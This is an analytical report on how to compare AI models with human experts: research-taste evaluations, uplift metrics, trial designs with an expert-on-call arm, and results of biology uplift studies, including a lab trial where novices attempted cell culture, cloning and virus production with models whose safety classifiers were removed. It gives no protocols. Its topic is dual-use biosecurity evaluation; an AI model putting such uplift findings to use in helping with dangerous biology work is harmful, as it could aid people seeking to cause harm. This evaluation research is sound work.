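To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn have the person or model under test describe experiments in words. A second AI model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result without interpreting it or being told whether it is working for a person or a model. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor and 120 hours overall. This design largely removes the risk of losing marks because a program failed, which may have happened to the biologists in ABC-Bench.

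Jaffe and Sherburn's human baseline is unusually strong. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature before starting, knowing only the outline of the problem. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's average over six attempts is therefore compared with the best attempt from about three specialists.

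Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the best human needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the human's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score was lower and took 40 hours, and the human had reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1.

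| Model | Released | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
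| Best human attempt | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 (0.22 to 0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 all include 1, so they could be better or worse than the best human attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it also passed the experts, at 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96). That comparison used only six of the tasks.

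The choice of measure matters here as much as it does for AISI's "90% better" figure. Opus 5.5 reached a given score with less than half the processor time the experts needed, but its final result was only 14% further above the weak solution than theirs. Progress on these tasks slows as the score rises, so a large saving in time leads to only a small improvement in the final result. The two measures also show different trends. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (from 1.7 to 5.0), while the final result has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

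The figure of 2.30 is also an indirect estimate. Once a model has passed the best human score, the speed at which it reached that score doesn't show how much further it can go. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and multiplied the result by an estimate of Opus 5's advantage over the experts. Their interval accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation in the models' runs, but treats the human results as fixed. Each task had about three human participants, so one stronger recruit could have raised the best human score on that task considerably. Since the interval's lower limit is only 1.15, Opus 5.5 could plausibly have been level with a different panel of experts.

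In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people still did some things better than Fable 5.1. The strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also bundled several changes together, while people usually changed one thing at a time and gave up on bad ideas sooner. These habits are basic to any experimental science, so a model without them may do worse where results are noisier than in TasteVal, whose designers kept random variation in the scoring low.

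A language model sorted 540 of the AI models' final solutions by novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Of the human solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one, 8% changed a component, and none introduced a new component. TasteVal therefore compares how well people and models use known ideas, and gives no evidence about who would be better at finding new ones.

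Models may also depend on the clear score that each task provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of the tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version and would probably have done worse on it too, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5 would compare with experts under the same conditions.

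A model's lead in machine learning may not hold in a laboratory, because a biologist may wait weeks for a result and seldom has a score that immediately shows whether the last experiment was an improvement. As of December 2025, AISI had not reported tests of this kind for laboratory science, but it planned to measure skills including generating hypotheses, designing experiments and predicting their outcomes next.

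## What comparison would show that a model helps more than a human expert?

In almost all comparisons so far, experts and models did the same tasks separately, and evaluators compared their scores. But someone deciding whether to ask a model or an experienced colleague needs to know how well people do a task with each kind of help. Researchers have compared the two kinds of help in simulated surgery and school mathematics, but in biology they have mostly compared novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet.

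### Five scores

A full comparison needs five scores on the same tasks.

| Symbol | Who does the task | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| N | Novice with internet | What a beginner can do without a model or an expert |
| M | Novice with a model | What a similar beginner can do with a model's help |
| H | Novice with a human expert on call | What a similar beginner can do with an expert's help |
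| E | Unaided expert | How well an expert does the task personally |
| A | Model alone | How well the model does when nobody selects or changes its answers |

The uplift from the model is M − N, and the uplift from the human helper is H − N. The model helps more if M is higher than H. N doesn't affect which of them wins, but it shows whether either kind of help is worth having. The share of the gap between novices and experts that the model closes is

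(M − N) / (E − N)

A share of 0 means the model didn't help, and 1 means novices with the model did as well as unaided experts. Replacing M with H gives the share of the gap that a human helper closes.

Suppose novices score 20% with the internet, 50% with a model and 60% with an expert on call. Experts score 80%, and the model alone scores 85%. On a benchmark, the model would be five points ahead of the experts, but the expert helps novices more. Novices gain 40 points with the expert, which is two-thirds of the gap between their internet score and the experts' score, and 30 points with the model, which is half of it.

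*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions for studies of harmful uplift: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. This minimum doesn't include people with a human helper. That is reasonable for measuring what a model adds to resources anyone can already use, since few people planning harm have an expert willing to help them. But these three conditions can't show whether the model helps more than a knowledgeable friend would.

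Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as M/N, the ratio of novices' scores with the model to their scores without it. This ratio is easy to read and works for any kind of score. But a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 15% to 75%, and the ratio becomes infinite if novices score zero without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has enabled novices to do something they couldn't do before. The share of the gap between novices and experts that the model closes becomes unstable when experts score only slightly higher than novices.

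*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, even though M − N can be zero or negative.

### Why an expert's score doesn't measure an expert's help

If a novice can copy out a written question, send it to an expert and submit the reply, H will be close to E. In lab work, H can be far below E, because a remote expert knows only what the novice thinks to mention, and the novice may lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

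The novice's score with an expert's help (H) can also be higher than the expert's score alone (E). A novice with an afternoon can search the literature, rule out the simple explanations, and ask the expert only about the hardest step, while an expert working alone for 20 minutes doesn't have time for that search and checking.

Experts also find it hard to put what they know into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in teaching. Novices replied to students' mistakes with no guidance, with a three-step framework drawn from interviews with expert tutors, or with one of three versions written by a language model. The researchers measured how far each reply fell short of an expert's reply to the same student. This is a good way to measure help because both replies address the same case. But the experts'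 guidance was written in advance, so the experiment doesn't compare the model's help with that of an expert who can answer questions.

Likewise, the best models' 40-point lead over experts on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions is only indirect evidence that these models would help a novice more than an expert would.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, covers all but one of the five conditions, the human helper. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. All the work took place on a computer.

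The novices were in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between conditions, doing one task with models and the next with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single long coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned the task and the condition.

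Novices in the model arm could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. The internet arm had to use a search setting without AI summaries. The researchers couldn't rule out secret use of models elsewhere, but most of those answering written questions worked on site for hourly pay with no bonus, so they had little reason to cheat.

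The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Novices had up to 1.5 hours per question on the pathogen, virology and molecular biology tests, up to five hours per ABC-Bench task, and up to 13 hours for one long virology task. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After adjustment for variability, accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% with only the internet. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", which confuses odds with accuracy, since 17% is about 3.4 times 5%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) repeats the mistake in its table of earlier studies. The gain is still large, but novices with models got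 most of the questions wrong.

Novices with models did better than the internet arm on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the long virology task, they scored 0.534 and the internet arm scored 0.582, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind that task, which probably left less for a model to find.

### How much of the gap the models closed

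Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 with the internet and 0.413 with models, while experts scored 0.310. On the virology test, the scores were 0.051, 0.277 and 0.222. The shares of the gap closed are therefore

Pathogen test: (0.413 − 0.104) / (0.310 − 0.104) = 1.5

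Virology test: (0.277 − 0.051) / (0.222 − 0.051) = 1.3

On the molecular biology test, experts scored 0.325 and novices with models scored 0.253, so the share of the gap closed was below 1. The best model alone scored 0.492, well above the experts. A model's own score can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it helps novices.

ABC-Bench gave both higher and lower shares of the novice-expert gap closed by models. On its fragment-design task, novices scored 0.167 with the internet and 0.778 with models. The experts tested by Liu and colleagues averaged 0.33, which would put the share at about 3.7. That figure is not very meaningful, because the experts' standard error was 0.12 and their lead over novices without models was only 0.16. On the benchmark's dual-use design task, both groups of novices scored zero and the experts averaged 0.22, so the models closed none of the gap.

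The evidence that models helped the novices is much stronger than the evidence that the novices outperformed experts. Even if each arm supplied two independent answers to each of the 40 pathogen questions, the standard error of the novices' score of 0.413 would be about 0.055. Their lead over the experts was 0.103, which is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' score. On the 60 virology questions, the lead was 0.055 and the standard error about 0.041. The novices' gains over the internet arm were almost five times their combined standard errors on both tests. The true uncertainty is larger in every case because the same ten people wrote all of the answers.

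### The experts' 15 to 30 minutes

The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts could use any resources except language models and colleagues.

Novices without a model hardly improved between checkpoints, despite the extra time. Extra time may help experts more, because they know what to look for. To catch up, the experts would have needed to raise their score from 0.222 to 0.277 on the virology test and from 0.310 to 0.413 on the pathogen test. Either increase seems possible with three times as long, but nobody has measured it.

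The half-hourly checkpoints partly solve this problem, because comparing the novices' answers after 30 minutes with the experts' final answers would give both groups roughly the same time. On the pathogen test, novices with models improved as they worked, so a comparison at 30 minutes would probably favour them less than the published one. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined novice could achieve with more time should give the experts more time too.

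### Why models alone often beat the novices who used them

On most benchmarks with available scores, the best model alone did better than novices using models. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422.

Part of this difference comes from choosing the best model after seeing the results. The novices didn't know which of their models was strongest on a given test, and about half of them expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. On the pathogen test, the novices scored 0.413, almost the same as the average model's 0.411.

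The novices also seem to have trusted the models too little. About 83% of them tried to verify what a model told them, which is sensible in general but risky for someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers found that novices who deferred more to the models scored higher. If novices had kept the best model's answer on half of the molecular biology questions and used their own on the rest, with 5% of their own answers correct, they would have scored about 0.27, compared with their actual score of 0.253. Each question had 4 to 10 statements, and an answer had to identify all the correct ones, so a novice who changed one tick on a perfect answer got the question wrong.

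Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very difficult questions, was an exception. Novices with models scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the novices' score reflects only five correct answers out of 18. Some participants had found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

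Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio for such cases, which divides M by the higher of N and A. A ratio above 1 means that the person and the model did better together than either did alone. The ratio was about 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.5 on the molecular biology test. When the ratio is below 1, the model may still have helped the novice, but the novice would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. That is possible on a written test but not when the task is to grow cells.

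### Trials with a human helper

A limited search found no laboratory science trial in which a separate arm of novices had a human expert on call, though one may exist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists studies that mostly compare a model against web search. Participants in the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) worked without human guidance.

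*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In this pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten novices attempted a common procedure with bacteria, half with a model and half with only the internet. An expert offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. This kept people moving through the procedure, but the study can't separate the effect of the expert's help from the effects of the model and the internet. If the internet group got stuck more often and so received more help, the expert's help also reduced the measured benefit of the model.

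The closest trials with the right comparison groups come from surgical training, where medical students practised removing a brain tumour on a simulator. The AI systems in these trials were programs that analysed measurements from the simulator, not language models.

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 students to feedback from an AI tutoring program, feedback from a senior trainee surgeon who watched remotely, or no feedback. The students practised five times, with five minutes for feedback between attempts, and then did a more realistic operation without help. A second program scored their technique from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), and the AI group finished 0.53 ahead of the instructor group. The instructor group did no better than the students without feedback.

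Human experts, who didn't know which group each student belonged to, saw a much smaller difference. On their seven-point scale, the AI group scored 4.63 and the instructor group 4.40, a gap of 0.23 (95% interval −0.59 to 1.06). The machine score may have favoured the AI group because both programs used data from the same simulator, while the instructors didn't know what the programs measured. That probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since the AI group also improved on eight measurements that its program hadn't taught.

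Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, repeated the comparison with 97 students and an instructor who taught in person. Both the program and the instructor now gave advice during and after the practice operations, and the instructor could demonstrate a technique. Students in a third group received only their scores after each attempt.

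| Human raters' score on the final task | Remote instructor trial | In-person instructor trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 4.63 | 4.30 |
| Human instructor | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Comparison group | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Gain from AI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gain from the instructor | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The gain from AI was slightly larger than the gain from the instructor in both trials, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the second trial, the comparison also depended on when researchers measured performance. By the fifth practice attempt, with help still available, the AI group was 0.33 ahead of the instructor group on the machine score. On the final task, without help, the two groups were almost level (−0.23 and −0.26). The program therefore seemed to help more than the instructor during practice, but not to teach more. Even its lead during practice is doubtful, because the same system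 gave the advice and calculated the score.

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) combined four studies of this kind, with 268 participants. The combined result favored AI by 0.20 points on the human raters' scale (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

These results don't transfer easily to a biologist asking a chatbot for help. Several times a second, the surgical programs received exact data on force and movement that no instructor can see. A language model usually knows only what the novice types or photographs, so a human expert at the bench would see more than the model does.

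### The missing trial

A trial in laboratory science would need at least three groups of novices: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and a model, and one with the internet and a human expert on call. Random assignment would make these groups similar at the start. Unaided experts and the model alone would also attempt the same tasks.

The hardest decision is how available the human expert should be. If the model is allowed to reply faster and be available more often, the comparison measures how useful each helper is in practice. To find out whose advice is better, researchers would have to remove those differences, for example by having an expert on duty throughout each session and delaying the model's replies to match the expert's. A model could win the first comparison through speed alone and lose the second. With enough participants, researchers could run both and see how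 much of the model's lead comes from speed and availability.

It also matters whether the expert is physically present. An expert at the bench can see a mistake that the novice hasn't noticed and can demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe. In the surgical trials, the instructor group improved quickly when the instructor was present but not when they were remote. The in-person instructors also gave advice during the operation, so presence may not be the only reason. In the laboratory trial without human guidance, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which also suggests that seeing a procedure helps.

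The fairest comparison for a text-only model would be an arm in which human experts also help novices only by text. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which 165 British pupils received mathematics help by chat, from a model or from human tutors, so the format is practical. If novices can send photographs to the model, they should be able to send them to the remote expert too. But results from this arm would provide little evidence about how the model compares with an expert standing beside the novice. Researchers who want to claim that a model can replace a supervisor would need a second human arm with the expert in the room.

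Text chat can also hide whether a model or a human expert is helping, because both kinds of reply can appear in the same window with similar delays and length limits. Many participants would still guess correctly from the style, so researchers should ask them at the end which they think they had. Hiding the participants' groups from the raters who mark the results is easier and matters more. The raters also have to agree with each other. In the in-person surgical trial, the two blinded raters agreed barely more often than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.02).

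Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion, such as an instrument reading. They also suggest dividing the procedure into parts that each participant attempts even after failing an earlier one. In a trial comparing a model's help with an expert's, this would show which parts each kind of help works for. A model might help more with planning and calculations, for example, and an expert with handling cells. Measuring performance with help and then testing everyone without it would distinguish how well each helper assists with the task from how well it teaches.

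Researchers would have to keep AI out of both the control arm and the human-expert arm. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people in a control group can use commercial models at home after a session, which is harder to prevent in a trial lasting weeks. The experts could also use these models, and if they checked each answer with a chatbot before replying, the human arm would become a second model arm.

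### How many novices and how many helpers

A trial that compares a model with an expert needs far more people than one that compares a model with the internet, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the internet, 40% with an expert on call and 50% with a model. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 36 novices per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's advantage over the internet, and about 385 per arm to have the same chance of detecting its advantage over the expert. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detection in safety studies, which would raise the number for the expert comparison to about 640 per arm.

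To show that AI and human help are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared no hints, hints written by human tutors and hints written by ChatGPT in an experiment with 274 people. It found no significant difference in learning between the two kinds of hint, which is weaker evidence than its title suggests. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses, sets the limit at a quarter of a standard deviation. With that limit, a simple two-arm comparison would need about 275 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the helpers are truly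 equal.

The number of experts matters too. Novices who share a helper tend to get similar results, so the results of a trial with two helpers depend heavily on how good those two people are. The remote surgical trial had two instructors for the 24 students in its human arm, or about 12 students each. If a tenth of the variation in results came from differences between instructors, those 24 students would provide about as much information as 11 students who each had their own instructor. For the same total hours, recruiting a dozen helpers to work with a few novices each would be better than hiring two.

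### Crossover trials for experts

Experts may also want to know whether a model would help them more than another expert would. A biologist, for example, could ask a colleague instead. Ordinary trials are an inefficient way to compare the two because experts differ so much in skill. A postdoc with three years at the bench and a professor with 20 may both qualify, and a small trial could easily put most of the stronger people in one group.

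A crossover trial compares each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with a model. Half start with the internet and half with the model. Researchers also swap which task goes with which condition, in case one task is easier.

In a crossover trial, each expert works in both conditions. If the experts' scores vary equally in the two conditions and each expert's two scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimated benefit is (1 − r)/2 times that of an ordinary trial with the same number of people. With a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is one-fifth, so 20 experts in a crossover trial give about as much precision as 100 in an ordinary one. Each expert has to do two tasks, but recruiting specialists is usually harder than getting a second afternoon from those who have already agreed to take part.

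Researchers could add a third matched task on which each expert can consult a colleague. The three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so 24 experts would allow four per order.

The main weakness of a crossover design is that people remember what they learn. An expert who picks up a useful method from the model can use it again in the internet condition, which makes the model look less helpful than it was. The ten novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* may have carried knowledge over, since they alternated between conditions for two months. A break between tasks doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers can choose tasks that share few methods, and can check whether the model's benefit is larger when they compare only the first task each person did. That check compares two separate groups of experts, so it loses the crossover's precision.

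## Does a model's help carry over to the laboratory, and do experts gain from it too?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models had about four times the odds of a correct answer, but every task was done on a computer. In the largest randomised trial in a physical laboratory, novices with models finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet. Developers have also run trials with trained biologists, and recent ones found sizeable gains on written plans, but they didn't test laboratory work.

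### Eight weeks at the bench

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

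Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which arm they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which arm a sample came from.

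The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that can't replicate on its own, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three.

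| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would have occurred about 76% of the time.

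Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. The model arm's 14-point lead just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and on average its members succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 17 points and significant (P = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions after random assignment, and it was one of several tests, so it is weaker evidence than its P value suggests.

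Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It treats the effects on different tasks as related, so a fairly clear result on one task pulls the estimates for the others towards it. The analysis put the success rate for the core sequence at 1.32 times the internet arm's, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was 0.79, and the estimate is higher because of evidence from the other tasks. The figure usually quoted from the trial, 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62), is a prediction for a hypothetical further task of the same kind.

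Both intervals include no benefit as well as a doubling. But even a ratio of 2.35 would raise the internet arm's success rate from 6.6% to only about 16%, so most novices would still have failed.

Models had a more consistent effect on how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in cloning, the completion rate was higher in the model arm. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who gives up at the second step also misses every later one, so an early lead carries forward. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

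### What so few successes do to a trial

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core sequence, or about 14 people against 31. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected somewhat lower rates, 12% and 27%. Five people in the internet arm and four in the model arm finished. Chance alone can easily change a count of five by two, and two more completions in the model arm would have put it ahead.

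A rare outcome gives a trial less information per participant. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds requires about 130 people per arm if half of the control group succeeds, but about 400 if only 6.6% does. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect its planners expected, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

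Active Site correctly explains that the rate was low because a person had to succeed at all three core tasks, so the chances multiply. Only people who had managed cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and at cloning had been unrelated, fewer than two people in the internet arm (12% × 18%) and about two in the model arm would have completed the sequence. In fact, five did in the internet arm and four in the model arm. A small group of capable people apparently succeeded repeatedly, and the main result depended on how random assignment happened to divide that group.

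### What experts would have added

The trial did not include unaided experts or novices who could consult an expert. A few trained biologists working under the same conditions would have shown how much of the failure was due to inexperience and how much to the set-up. After the trial ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which arm, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success by a factor of five because of experimental constraints. If experts had tried the task beforehand, they would probably have exposed the problem.

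Expert scores would also make it possible to measure how much of the gap between novices and experts the models closed. If 90% of trained biologists had succeeded at cell culture, for example, the 14-point gain would have closed 40% of a 35-point gap. Without an expert score, the same gain could be most of the gap or only a small part of it.

An arm in which novices had an expert on call would have helped to explain the result. If 40% of those novices had completed the core sequence, that would have indicated that novices could do the work with good advice and that the models' advice fell short. If only 10% had finished, that would have indicated that even good advice wasn't enough and that the novices needed more practice or more time. The arm could have been small, since a few dozen novices are enough to distinguish a completion rate of 40% from one of 6%.

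### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot at Los Alamos by Romero-Severson and colleagues did include experts, but it had only ten participants. They had to introduce a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, which took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, the o1 group would still have led by at least this much in about a quarter of such trials.

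After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory instruments then confirmed the protein for three people in the model group and two in the internet group, a difference of one person. Experts had offered help to both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy, because most people managed it without a model. They recommend procedures that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The Active Site trial shows that this is risky, because if almost nobody succeeds with a model either, the trial can detect only a very large effect. A task that about half of novices can do is better for measuring moderate gains, while a very hard one suits researchers who only want to know whether a model lets people do something they couldn't do without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend scoring each part of a procedure separately,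 which works for both kinds of task.

They also argue that watching people work matters as much as counting successes. Their sessions revealed two problems that a pass rate would not have recorded. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. This seemed to stop when they switched to o1, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

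### AISI's novices

AISI has reported more encouraging results. Its odds ratio of 4.7 for writing a feasible protocol comes from non-experts planning work on paper. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

AISI says that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks in the laboratory, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Its trends report doesn't give the number of participants or their success rates. The fact that novices can succeed with a model doesn't show that they succeed more often than novices without one.

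The link between heavier use and success does not show that the model caused the success. Suppose that the model gives no useful help. Half of the novices are highly motivated, send it 40 messages each and succeed 60% of the time through persistence. The other half send it ten messages each and succeed 20% of the time. Heavy users are then three times as likely to succeed because they are more motivated.

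Success can also affect how many messages people send to the model. Someone whose cells survive the first week has more steps left to ask about, while someone whose cells die may stop working and stop asking. If people who are struggling ask the most questions, however, comparing message counts with results can hide a real benefit.

In the Active Site trial, people who used models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This result neither confirms nor contradicts AISI's pattern, because the interval is wide and the same biases apply. To find out whether heavier use helps, researchers would have to vary it at random. For example, they could give a randomly chosen half of the model arm extra training or regular prompts to consult the model, then compare everyone in the two halves, regardless of how much each person used it.

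### Why high test scores didn't lead to success in the laboratory

A co-author of Active Site's trial points out in a post for METR (2026) that the models available to participants included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices with access to such a model still failed at most of the work.

The traditional explanation is manual skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology is learned much like plumbing or surgery, by watching someone experienced and failing many times under their supervision. Even transferring a liquid depends on the speed of the hand, the angle of the pipette tip and the thickness of the liquid, and students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A chatbot can describe these movements, but it can't correct a student's technique without seeing it.

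The trial only partly supports this. Participants preferred YouTube to any single model, which is consistent with it. But about 80% of them passed the liquid-measuring test, and more than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, which researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Success rates were lowest in the later tasks, including cloning, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right materials before any hands-on work starts.

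The strongest evidence for another explanation also comes from cloning. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model arm as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested several wrong items, and some then used the wrong ones.

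| Model arm, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used suitable materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on work, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, regardless of their manual skill.

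If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the arm instead of 16%. This is an upper estimate, because people who choose the right materials are probably also more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. It also doesn't measure uplift, because bad plans may have ruined just as many attempts in the internet arm. But it does mean manual skill can't account for the whole result.

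Hong and colleagues found that bad plans often came from the models, which frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants in the model arm submitted their first requests sooner than those in the internet arm, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist would have caught some of these errors, but a novice learns that something is wrong only days later, when nothing grows, and can't tell whether the plan or the handling was at fault.

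Participants in the model arm came to distrust the models somewhat. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that models were helping them, while participants in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped. People can realise that some of a model's advice is bad and still find it much harder to tell which part.

Poor questions probably also contributed. Participants had no well-formed benchmark questions to give the model, and 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions than newer models do. Because a vague question makes a wrong answer more likely, the effects of poor questions and model errors are hard to separate.

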